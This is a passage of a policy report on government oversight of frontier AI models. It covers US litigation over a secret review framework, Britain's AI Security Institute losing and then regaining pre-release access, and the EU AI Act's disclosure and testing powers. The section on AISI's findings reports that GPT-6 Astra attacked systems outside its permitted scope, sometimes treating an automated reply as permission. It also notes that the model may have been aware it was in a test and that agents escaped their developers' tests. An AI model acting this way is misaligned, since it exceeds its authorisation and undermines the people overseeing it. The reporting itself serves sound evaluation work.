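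In August, however, a White House official had said, when asked about the framework, that things being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". The complaint attributes the remark to an unnamed official who spoke to Axios on 3 August, four days before Protect Democracy asked for the text. TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety* repeated it in September and attributed it to a White House spokesperson.

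The remark supports Protect Democracy's reading of the order, that "classified" describes the benchmark but not the framework. That reading isn't decisive, because officials can classify a document without an executive order telling them to, and an anonymous comment to a reporter doesn't declassify anything. But the remark is evidence of the framework's status on 3 August, and it is hard to reconcile with a claim of grave damage three months later.

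Officials may have classified the framework after the request arrived. The 2009 rules allow this only document by document, and the agency head, the deputy head or another designated senior official must take part in the decision or direct it. Alternatively, the official may have been speaking loosely, or only some passages may be secret, such as a description of the threshold. If only some passages are secret, the government should be able to release the rest. Parts of the seven pages very probably repeat the published order, which already gives the 30-day limit and the role of trusted partners.

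The markings on the document should show a court when it was classified, at what level and on whose authority. The judge could also ask who attended the meetings on 4 August. If company employees without security clearances read the framework there, it would be hard to argue that officials were treating it as highly secret.

Exemption 3 covers records that another statute specifically requires or allows agencies to withhold. The Justice Department's summary of *Project Priv. Surveillance Accountability Inc. v. ODNI* (2025) reports that the same district court treated Exemptions 1 and 3 as raising essentially the same question. Intelligence officials had relied on a statute that protects intelligence sources and methods, and they had classified the information for the same purpose.

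ONCD relies instead on the 2015 information-sharing law, which is much more specific. It protects "cyber threat indicators" and "defensive measures" that others share with the government. An indicator might be the address of a server used in an attack, or a description of a software flaw. A framework that officials wrote is neither an indicator nor a defensive measure, although it might contain a passage based on a company's warning. The law therefore looks like the government's weakest ground for withholding the whole document. Its possible expiry on 30 September makes little difference, because the law would still protect information shared before it lapses.

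Exemption 5 covers messages within and between agencies that the government could keep from an opponent in a lawsuit. ONCD invokes the privileges for officials' advice, legal advice, and communications with the President and his close advisers. To use the privilege for officials' advice, an agency has to show that a record predates a decision and was part of the discussion leading up to it. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that agencies can't use this privilege to hide the rules they actually apply. The framework is dated 31 July, and officials announced that it was final.

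Sharing the framework with companies creates another problem for withholding it under Exemption 5. In 2001 the Supreme Court refused to treat outsiders with their own interests at stake as part of the agency. AI developers discussing rules for their own products seem to be such outsiders. The government may have a better chance with the presidential communications privilege, which can cover final documents. But in 2013 a judge of the same district court ordered the release of an unclassified presidential directive on foreign aid, partly because officials had distributed it widely within the government.

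The public evidence favours releasing much of the framework, unless the government can show that it was properly classified. The law allows the judge to review the document confidentially, which would resolve much of the uncertainty.

### The draft order

The government has a much stronger case for withholding the draft order of 24 May. Drafts are among the clearest examples of material that predates a decision. This one includes ONCD's discussion of legal authorities with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on what the law permits.

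The draft is dated three days after Trump's cancelled signing and two days after Politico published a leaked draft. Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, called the signed order nearly identical to the leaked draft, and Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called it nearly identical to the draft whose signing Trump had postponed. Releasing passages that match the signed order should do little harm. But the differences might show how officials settled on a 30-day review, which is the sort of discussion that Exemption 5 protects.

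The government cites this draft as its record of the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. The draft predates both programmes and the order Trump signed calling for them. Freedom-of-information law entitles people to existing records but doesn't oblige the government to write an explanation. If the agencies searched properly, they may have set up both programmes without any separate document stating their legal basis. The public would then still not know which statute, if any, the administration relies on, even if its claim to withhold the draft is sound.

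A recent case over similar privileges is not encouraging for requesters. The Justice Department refused to release its analysis of whether a US digital currency would need new legislation, citing the privileges for internal deliberation and legal advice. A researcher at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sued in 2026. The suit was dismissed and the analysis was not made public, according to the Cato Institute's *Why Is President Trump’s DOJ Protecting Biden’s CBDC Plan?* (2026).

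### The letters naming trusted partners

The 28 remaining records are emails and one Commerce Department letter telling AI developers which trusted partners could use a covered model before release. The government says it drew the names from confidential customer lists that developers had submitted to ONCD.

Customer lists are natural candidates for Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential commercial information obtained from people or companies outside the government. In 2019 the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court dropped the older requirement that disclosure cause substantial competitive harm, but agencies must still meet the 2016 foreseeable-harm rule. A rival that obtained Marlow's list could approach each customer with a cheaper offer, which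 is an obvious commercial harm.

But the letters contain the government's decisions as well as the companies' information. Suppose Marlow submits the names of 30 customers and officials approve 22. Exemption 4 may protect the names, which came from Marlow, especially if publishing them would expose its customer base. It is much less suited to protecting the number approved, the date of the decision or the criteria officials applied, because those came from the government. Officials could release those details for each developer and still black out every customer's name.

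The claim under Exemption 1 is plausible for some of the names. A trusted partner may have access to a model that can break into networks, and foreign spies could use a public list to work out where to look for it. A hospital on the list might also be using the model to find urgent weaknesses in its own systems. But the government sent most of these names to private companies by email. Officials are not allowed to put classified information in ordinary email, so the government would need to explain whether the developers received the messages on secure systems or somebody classified them later.

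Exemption 3 again looks weak, because a customer's name is not normally a threat indicator or a defensive measure. A letter that also described a vulnerability in the customer's network could contain protected information, but the government would have to separate that passage from the rest.

The earliest message dates from 25 June, about five weeks before the framework, so officials were deciding who could use unreleased models before they had finished the rules for choosing. In late June the Commerce Department restored access to Mythos 5 only for selected trusted partners, and OpenAI agreed at the government's request to limit new models to partners the government had vetted. The early messages may concern those arrangements, in which case the criteria in the July framework may not explain how officials made the decisions.

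As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

### Favouritism between firms

The dispute over trusted partners is partly about money, because a software company with early access to a powerful model can build products on it, or repair its own systems, weeks before competitors can. Two businessmen filed statements supporting Protect Democracy's motion. Arthur Rothrock heads a company that makes AI software for lawyers (Rothrock, 2026, *Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock*), and Tom Chavez invests in AI start-ups (Chavez, 2026, *Declaration of Tom Chavez*). Rothrock's company had already sued the government in June.

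Protect Democracy argues that secrecy makes favouritism easy, because invited companies know rules that their competitors do not, and a rejected customer may never learn why officials turned it down. In its August request, the group cited Wall Street Journal reporting that Trump took a close personal interest in how much companies gave to his political causes. Its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026), adds that the administration has retaliated against AI companies that set limits on the use of their technology.

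A court ruling gives that worry some support. In August a federal judge found that government measures against Anthropic, including the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, were "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The case did not concern the review framework, but it shows that the administration has singled out a leading developer without adequate legal grounds. Its assurances alone are therefore a poor answer to questions about how it now treats Anthropic's models.

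Much of what Protect Democracy describes has innocent explanations. The government had to discuss a voluntary framework with the companies expected to use it, and only a few companies build models at this level. The order ties early access to protecting critical infrastructure, so a power company might reasonably get it before a start-up. Developers also help choose the partners, so if a hospital didn't get early access to Tern, Marlow may simply have left it off the list. According to TechRadar, the White House has argued that parts of the process need to stay secret because security tests could contain classified information.

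It is also unclear why Anthropic received an order with a 90-minute deadline while OpenAI negotiated limits on its models in private. The reason could be favouritism, a difference in the models' risks, or lessons that officials learned from the first episode. No public evidence so far shows that officials approved or rejected a partner for political reasons.

A count for each developer would help to distinguish these explanations. If officials approved 28 of one company's 30 proposed partners within three days, but took three weeks to approve ten of its rival's 30, they would need to explain the difference. They might have a good reason, such as weaker security among the rival's customers, and published criteria would let outsiders judge it. Because the 2009 rules forbid officials to classify information to restrain competition, a large unexplained gap would also raise doubts about whether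 the secrecy was justified.

Axios noted that US allies outside the process also don't know how the administration plans to carry out the policy, and the White House has not disclosed whether any foreign government is among the trusted partners.

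## Britain's testers and the US request to hold models back

Britain's AISI had more to lose than any other foreign tester from a US policy of reviewing American models first. It had been testing leading models before release since 2024. In September 2026 Anthropic launched a powerful model without giving it to AISI, and Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had reviewed them. In October a British minister announced that AISI was testing the latest models, but he would not promise that the testing would continue.

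### What the two governments agreed to share

The British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding in April 2024 that provided for joint testing, shared access and staff exchanges, according to the AI Security Institute. Governments generally use such memorandums for promises they do not intend to be legally binding, and this one could not require any company to hand over a model.

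Later that year, the institutes published joint reports on their pre-release tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet (19 November) and OpenAI's o1 (18 December). Each institute ran its own tests on both models. Both reports covered hacking, biology, and software and AI development, and the Claude report also covered the model's safeguards. For hacking, the US institute used public challenges, and the UK institute added private ones that the models were unlikely to have seen in training.

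The US institute reported that o1 solved 18 of 40 public hacking challenges (45 per cent), while the best earlier model solved 14 (35 per cent). A difference this small could be due to chance. A second tester using different tasks can help show whether such a difference is real.

The public reports came too late to affect either release. The report on the upgraded Claude came out four weeks after Anthropic launched it, and the report on o1 came out 13 days after OpenAI launched it. Only what the institutes told the companies privately could have changed the models before launch.

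Most other sharing between governments concerns methods. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like AISI, and several of these bodies meet in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. In July 2025 AISI reported on a joint exercise in testing AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The members worked on how to test agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity threats. They could use models already on the market, so no government had to trust another with an unreleased one. AISI's May 2026 agreement with its Australian counterpart likewise covers research findings and good practice in testing. The 2024 agreement with the United States also included access to models.

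### Who decides what an ally may see

Intelligence services share secrets under an older rule, originator control, which lets whoever supplied a piece of information decide who else may see it. If the CIA gives a report to Britain's MI6, MI6 needs the CIA's permission before showing it to France. Allies share more under this rule because they keep some control over the information.

British courts have not treated the control principle, under which the country that supplies intelligence decides whether it can be disclosed, as absolute. In 2010 the Court of Appeal in London ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs based on US intelligence about the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee. Ministers had argued that the US might share less intelligence in future, but the court ordered publication largely because an American judge had already made similar findings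 public.

The rule is harder to apply to an AI test, which may have several originators. Suppose AISI tests Marlow's model, Tern, with a question that CAISI wrote from classified material. Marlow supplied the model, CAISI supplied the question and AISI produced the transcript. If the answer reveals a flaw, AISI might need American permission to describe it to Marlow, the only party that can fix it. The institutes could avoid this by agreeing before the test what each may tell the developer.

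Originator control would not by itself have entitled the White House to keep an Anthropic model from Britain, because Anthropic was the model's originator. AISI gets models from developers under voluntary agreements, so it doesn't depend on CAISI for them. The White House therefore had to persuade the companies or use some other legal power. It had used one in June, when the Commerce Department imposed export controls on two of Anthropic's models.

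### How AISI lost access to a model

In April 2026, Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and published its assessment, while most European cyber agencies had little contact with the company. Of the eight agencies whose officials spoke to Politico, only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model, and it had not been able to test it directly, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*.

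The June export controls barred all foreign nationals from the restricted Anthropic models, including employees of American AI companies. Later that month ONCD and the White House science office asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), which relied on one unnamed source, called it the first such request before a launch. In July CNBC's sources said the administration was now deciding who got early access to both companies' models. The White House called participation voluntary, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*.

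British officials were already worried about losing access to the newest models. In August the Financial Times reported that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government, had ordered an urgent assessment of the risks.

On 1 September Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 for a group of vetted American organisations. AISI did not get access, the first time it had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Two days later OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which AISI had tested beforehand.

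AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, confirmed both facts in a September letter to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. He wrote that Anthropic had made clear at the launch that "no organisations outside of the US had access", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. So Anthropic had not singled Britain out. Byrne complained to de Zoete on 7 September that AISI had taken almost two months to respond to the committee's request for a meeting, and had then offered a date when the committee's members were away (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

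### The request and its reversal

Politico reported the White House request on 24 September, two days after Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. According to *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*, a Reuters story published by CNA, Politico's sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official. They said ONCD had made the request and the administration wanted to secure US systems before American companies shared the models with partners. A British official then confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose story Business Standard published as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

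The request very probably happened, since sources in both governments confirmed it. Its date, its wording and the list of models it covered are not public. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to discuss it. In its statement, the British government said only that AISI was still working closely with the US government and the companies.

There is a similar mix of evidence for the reversal. The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had dropped the request. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) says that representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about it. The next day Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, said publicly that AISI was evaluating the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

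Google was not named in the reported request, so AISI's access to Argon did not show that OpenAI and Anthropic were sharing models with it again. Narayan also said that Britain had worked with Washington "to retain access" to models before release. As The Indian Express pointed out, ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. The word "retain" allowed Narayan to announce a success without admitting such a loss.

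When Bloomberg asked whether the arrangement would last, Narayan said a country that relies on others' technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome". He also said he was very confident AISI would be able to test the latest models. According to NDTV Profit, which carried the interview, he said a recent summit with King Charles III had brought ministers and technology executives together.

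Cavanaugh and Camilleri's figure of 17 days without access matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph stories. The real interruption may have been longer or shorter, because the dates of the request and its withdrawal are not public. AISI had no access to Mythos 5.1 for the 40 days between its launch and the Telegraph's story.

### Did the request cause the refusal?

LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* stated that the request led Anthropic to keep Mythos 5.1 from British officials, but it cited no source for the connection. News of the request came 23 days after the launch, but the White House could have made the request weeks earlier, so the timing neither confirms nor rules out the connection.

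In early September a British government source told the Financial Times that colleagues thought Anthropic might have acted at the US administration's request. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language summary of that story, noted that the suspicion was unconfirmed. Anthropic's launch announcement gives it some support. The company wrote that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more partners at home and abroad as soon as possible, so Washington evidently had some say in who received the model.

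Anthropic also had its own reasons to be careful. The export controls had forced it to withdraw its best models from the world market for weeks, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. Limiting the launch to American organisations was the safest way to avoid another withdrawal. The US government probably influenced the Mythos decision, but there is no proof that it specifically asked Anthropic to exclude AISI before 1 September.

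The senior US official's explanation was simpler. Reviewing models first "has been our policy with every new frontier model", the official told Politico, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. If so, the policy would have covered both Mythos 5.1 and Astra.

AISI's test of Astra is compatible with that claim if US agencies had the model first. OpenAI could have let the Americans start testing in early August and the British later that month, within the June order's 30-day access period. A personal blog, *gpt 6 astra goes critical and openai keeps the key* (2026), lists the US government among Astra's first testers, but this is weak evidence. The order in which the two governments received the model is not public. The test does rule out a complete ban on British access before release.

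The phrase "every new frontier model" is harder to defend as a description of what had happened. AISI published results on Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in the spring, and Axios described the June request to OpenAI as a first. The policy was therefore probably a few months old at most, and Bloomberg reported it as a change. Companies would also have struggled to follow it consistently if officials communicated it privately, one launch at a time.

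### What AISI found in Astra

AISI published its results on Astra on 28 September, four days after Politico's story. It had put the model through a simulated security test, with no live systems involved, to see whether Astra would attack systems outside the scope it was given. The testers had switched off the classifiers that normally block hacking, so the results describe how the model behaves without that protection.

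The testers counted completed supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they trust. GPT-6 Astra completed one in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and none for GPT-5.5, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

How reliable the comparison is depends on the number of runs. If Astra and Sol had the same number, the smallest that fits both percentages is 48 each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. If the runs were independent, a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. With more runs, it would be even less likely to be due to chance.

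Ambiguous instructions could also have raised the rate, so AISI rewrote them to say that only the listed, local parts of the environment were in scope. Astra still completed such attacks occasionally. It often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did, and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. Sometimes it treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of the attacks.

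AISI named Astra's awareness of the simulation as the main limitation. If Astra suspected that the targets were fake, it may have been more willing to attack them than real ones, or it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. After reading the transcripts and considering earlier incidents, AISI concluded only that it was "possible" Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

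OpenAI's account alone would have suggested a different result. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, OpenAI wrote that Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

Both sets of results can be right, because a model may misbehave less often in ordinary programming but more often when it has a hacking task and a tempting target outside the permitted area. OpenAI added a note on 9 September that an absence of failures in its tests did not establish that Astra was reliable in other settings. AISI tested the two models in one such setting and found the reverse ranking. A company deciding how closely to supervise Astra during security work would learn more from AISI's figure of 29.2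 per cent than from OpenAI's average over coding tasks.

The finding also shows why the timing of a second tester's access matters. AISI had the model before release but didn't publish its result until 25 days after release. Until then, customers had to choose their own precautions without the result, unless OpenAI had passed it on.

### The arguments over who tests first

The US government's stated reason has some merit. A model that finds software flaws quickly helps whoever has it first, and hospitals and power companies need time to repair their systems before attackers get a similar model. Each additional tester is also another place from which the model could be stolen.

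A second tester can also cause harm. The AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed that agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during one of its cyber exercises. The exercise compared two simulated networks using seven models and 122 runs. AISI later investigated why Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack. On 1 October it described changes to its security and acknowledged that work remained.

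But OpenAI and Anthropic, both American companies, had let agents escape from their own tests that summer. These incidents support one security standard for all testers more than they support keeping models from foreign ones. The standard could require isolated networks and people with the authority to stop a run. Testers would have to meet it before receiving a model, whichever government they worked for.

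It is also unclear how keeping a model from AISI would make American systems safer, since US agencies can look for flaws while the British test the same model. AISI works with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of Britain's signals intelligence agency GCHQ, and Washington might worry that an intelligence agency might want to keep a newly found flaw for its own use. The unnamed US official did not make that argument, and Washington could address this concern by requiring AISI to report flaws immediately.

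Britain's case rests on its exposure to attacks as well as its expertise. Its hospitals and companies will face attackers who use American models, whether or not British officials have seen those models. AISI also has several times CAISI's budget and publishes scores for named American models. If only US agencies test a model before release, and the White House doesn't let them publish, British ministers have to rely on the developer's account or on what the US government chooses to tell them.

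Waiting for a 30-day American review would also leave AISI only 12 days on Tern's timetable. In a later AISI exercise, GPT-6 Astra's median successful run took 42.6 hours. Testers can run many copies at once, but they have to find a fault in the test and correct it before they can start again.

The reasons the US has made public so far support a short head start for its testers, with a fixed end date, on models with exceptional hacking ability, but not an open-ended wait or one that covers every new model. In 2024 the US and British institutes tested models during the same period before release, which gave the Americans what they needed without delaying the British.

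### Testing since October

OpenAI's access agreement with AISI evidently survived. On 1 December AISI published results for GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, which had gone on general sale about two weeks earlier. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte* reports that OpenAI said AISI had tested a pre-release version. This is better evidence of restored access than Narayan's speech, because it concerns one of the two companies the White House had reportedly asked to hold models back.

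The test was Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing. Both models gained control of the target in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* reported that GPT-6.2 Astra took just over five hours. That was presumably its quickest run, since Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) reported a median of 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168.

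AISI had again switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. The network was also unusually simple, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended. But AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling" because it thought larger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve the models' results.

The NCSC used the results within a day, when its deputy chief technology officer, Peter Haigh, told British organisations to revisit their risk assessments. He also warned that the test did not prove AI could reliably break into any well-defended organisation. An American test with unpublished results could not have supported such specific public advice.

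It is less clear whether Anthropic has given AISI access to Mythos 5.1. AISI's posts up to 26 October include further work on Mythos 5 but no results for Mythos 5.1, and neither Anthropic nor AISI has announced that AISI received the newer model. AISI plans to run Zero Energy on other companies' models.

On 4 September, before the request became public, Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments from AI companies were still sufficient or whether he was considering legal requirements (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Her question was about the Hugging Face break-in, but it applies equally to access to models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI can no longer count on early access, and they want it to build up other work, such as setting standards for private testing firms. A statutory power to demand models,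 like the one the European Commission has, would need new legislation. It would also put American developers in a difficult position if Britain ordered them to provide a model that the US government had asked them to withhold.

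## The European Union: disclosure that the law can compel

Britain's testers have no legal power to demand a model, but the European Commission does. On 2 August 2026 it gained the power to enforce the EU AI Act against developers of general-purpose models (those that can handle many different tasks, such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude). Its AI Office sent the first formal letters three weeks later. By December the Commission had fined nobody, though it was reportedly preparing proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic.

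### What developers must test and write down

The Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. If Marlow sells Tern to customers in France, it becomes a "provider" with duties under the Act.

Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation of its model and give it to the AI Office on request. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XI, include the model's architecture and number of parameters, how the company trained it, the computing power and time this took, and the amount and origin of the data. These cover three of the four facts that Belfield suggested checking against one another, but not the capability the company predicted before training.

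Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations carries this risk. That threshold is a tenth of the general one in President Biden's 2023 order. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching the threshold, or of knowing that it will. The AI Office should therefore learn of Tern before the public does.

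Article 55 requires providers of these models to evaluate them with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). Providers must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model against theft. Their documentation must include the evaluation results and criteria. Failing to run an adequate test can itself be an infringement.

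Marlow could not avoid these duties by releasing Tern for download. The Act exempts some open-source models from some documentation requirements, but not models with systemic risk, as Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explained. The US framework reportedly excludes open-source models entirely.

All these duties took effect on 2 August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Providers of models already on the market when the duties took effect have until August 2027 to comply.

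### The Model Report

The Act does not specify how many transcripts a company must keep or when the AI Office can read them. A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025, is much more specific. Signing it is voluntary, and the signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48. A company that doesn't sign must still obey the Act and show in some other way that it does.

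The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires a Model Report for each model with systemic risk. Marlow would have to describe Tern and its intended behavior, justify its decision that the remaining risks are acceptable, and say what could make that justification fail. It would also have to describe its evaluations in full, including the access and resources the testers had, and attach at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs for each relevant evaluation.

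Random selection stops Marlow from picking its most flattering transcripts, but five are too few to reliably reveal a problem. Suppose Tern "solved" a task in 10 per cent of runs by finding the answer in a file left on the test machine. The chance that none of the five transcripts would show this is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The AI Office would need 29 transcripts for a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one such run. It can ask for that many, but it would first need some reason to suspect a problem.

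Marlow must provide the report by the time it puts Tern on the market. If the AI Office accepts that Marlow is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, as long as it provides an interim version without delay. Customers could then have been using Tern for three weeks before officials read the detailed results. A voluntary tester with access six weeks before launch would know less about Marlow's own tests but could still influence the release.

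The AI Office receives an unredacted copy, unless national security laws that apply to the signatory require redactions. Marlow can't black out a passage in that copy on the grounds that it is commercially sensitive.

However, the rules on outside testers have a gap. A signatory has to attach these testers' available reports only as far as its existing confidentiality obligations allow. If Marlow's agreement with CAISI forbade it to pass on CAISI's findings, Marlow could leave out CAISI's report even if nothing in the report was classified.

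The public gets far less information than the AI Office. Signatories publish a summary of the Model Report only if, and to the extent that, it is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risks. They may remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safety or security measures. The summary must still describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms. Marlow might therefore tell the public that Tern has moderate hacking ability, while the AI Office sees the 20 per cent success rate, the single attempt at each task and some of the transcripts.

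### From a letter to a possible fine

Suppose Tern is on sale and the AI Office doubts the 20 per cent figure. The Office may first discuss it with Marlow in a "structured dialogue". The Commission can then send a formal request under *Article 91* (European Commission's consolidated text). The request must state its legal basis and purpose, the information required, the deadline, and the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

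Marlow must answer the letter. Its lawyers can reply for it, but the company remains responsible for any errors. If the letter asked for the test settings and Marlow sent only the headline score, the answer would be incomplete even though the score was accurate.

If the information is insufficient, the AI Office can test Tern itself after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. *Article 92* in the European Commission's consolidated text also allows such tests for investigating systemic risks, for instance after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the tests.

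It can demand much more access than an ordinary customer gets. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists source code, the model's weights (its trained parameters) and the infrastructure that hosts it, and allows for every level of access that the company's own employees have. Marlow would have to ensure that no technical constraint materially impeded the evaluation, so supplying only the version that refuses to hack would not satisfy the request.

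The Commission can also make a developer switch off logs of the Commission's activity if necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This partly solves the problem of running 100 secret tasks on Marlow's servers. The tasks would still pass through the company's machines, but Marlow would have no authorised record of them.

If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can require Marlow to reduce the risk. It can also restrict Tern's availability or order its withdrawal. In an urgent case, it can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is initial evidence of an infringement and a risk of serious damage.

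Before fining Marlow, the Commission opens proceedings and sends the company its preliminary findings. Marlow can see the documents cited in the findings and has at least 21 days to respond. Its response can be no longer than 50 pages, plus annexes. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase any fine.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). For a company with €10 billion in turnover, that is €300 million. The €15 million limit applies to companies with turnover below €500 million.

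Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for ignoring a request, giving misleading information, refusing access to the model and breaking the Act's other rules. This weakens Marlow's incentive to answer honestly if its risk assessment was inadequate, because an honest answer could expose it to the same maximum fine as a false one. However, a false answer would be a separate infringement, and the Commission considers the gravity of an infringement when it sets a fine. To give a false answer, Marlow would also have to assume that neither an independent test nor an employee would reveal the truth. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office has set up a channel for whistleblowers.

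The Commission has five years from the conduct to impose a fine. Each new request restarts the five-year period, up to a normal limit of ten years.

### Fear of leaks

Companies worried about disclosure before the first letters went out. When Google agreed to sign the Code in July 2025, its president of global affairs, Kent Walker, warned that requirements exposing trade secrets could discourage the development of AI models in Europe. Disclosing a model's weights carries the greatest risk, because anyone who stole them would have the whole model and could try to remove its safeguards.

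Article 78 of the AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets, source code and security interests. They may request only the data they strictly need, must guard it against cyberattacks, and must delete it once they no longer need it. The Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators, but only those bound by an arrangement that guarantees adequate confidentiality.

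Outside experts are another possible source of leaks, since someone who tests Tern in March might advise Marlow's rival in September. Before appointing an expert, the Commission must consider the expert's contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months and whether their security arrangements are adequate. The developer can object to an appointment but cannot veto it. The Commission may dismiss an expert who fails to protect confidential information.

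The accused company's right to a defence can also expose other companies' secrets. If the case against Marlow relied on a rival's test results, Marlow would want to check them. The European Commission would show the unredacted file only to named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts, who must not pass the contents to Marlow. It can, in exceptional circumstances, withhold some documents even from them.

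The Commission can require a company that claims confidentiality to justify the claim for each document or part of one, supply a redacted version and briefly describe each piece of information it removed. If the company doesn't comply, the Commission may treat the material as not confidential. If the Commission disagrees with a claim, the company has a week to object before disclosure. The Commission can overrule the objection in a reasoned decision, but must then wait at least another week before releasing the information. These rules cover what the Commission discloses to others and give the company no right to withhold material from the Commission itself.

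These protections are reasonable as written, but secrecy rules don't make a computer secure. Switching off the developer's logs would also make it harder for Marlow to prove that a leak came from the evaluation. The regulation allows the Commission to test models on the developers' own infrastructure, and doing so whenever it doesn't need a copy would reduce the danger.

### The letters of August 2026

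The AI Office sent its first requests on 24 August, according to Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents general-purpose AI companies in the EU. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because 29 August was a Saturday and Mätzler saw the process first-hand.

The letters were titled "Simple request for information", which could mislead a recipient. According to Mondaq, a company that receives a "simple" request about certain AI systems built on top of models need not answer, though it risks a fine if it answers incorrectly. Article 91 makes no such exception for providers of general-purpose models.

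One set of letters, on copyright and transparency, went to more than 30 companies that had neither published detailed summaries of their training data nor joined informal talks with the AI Office. Another set concerned safety and security. The Commission did not publish the recipients' names. But in October its executive vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed that it had demanded information from OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026) reported. It is not clear which set the Chinese companies received.

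The security letters asked how companies prevent people or other AI systems from stealing their models, and how they monitor use after release. They also asked what access outside evaluators get and how the company responds to their recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. These questions are useful because a company can truthfully report that experts tested its model without mentioning that they had only two days and only the version customers use. Outsiders could not answer these questions from the system cards that OpenAI and Anthropic had published.

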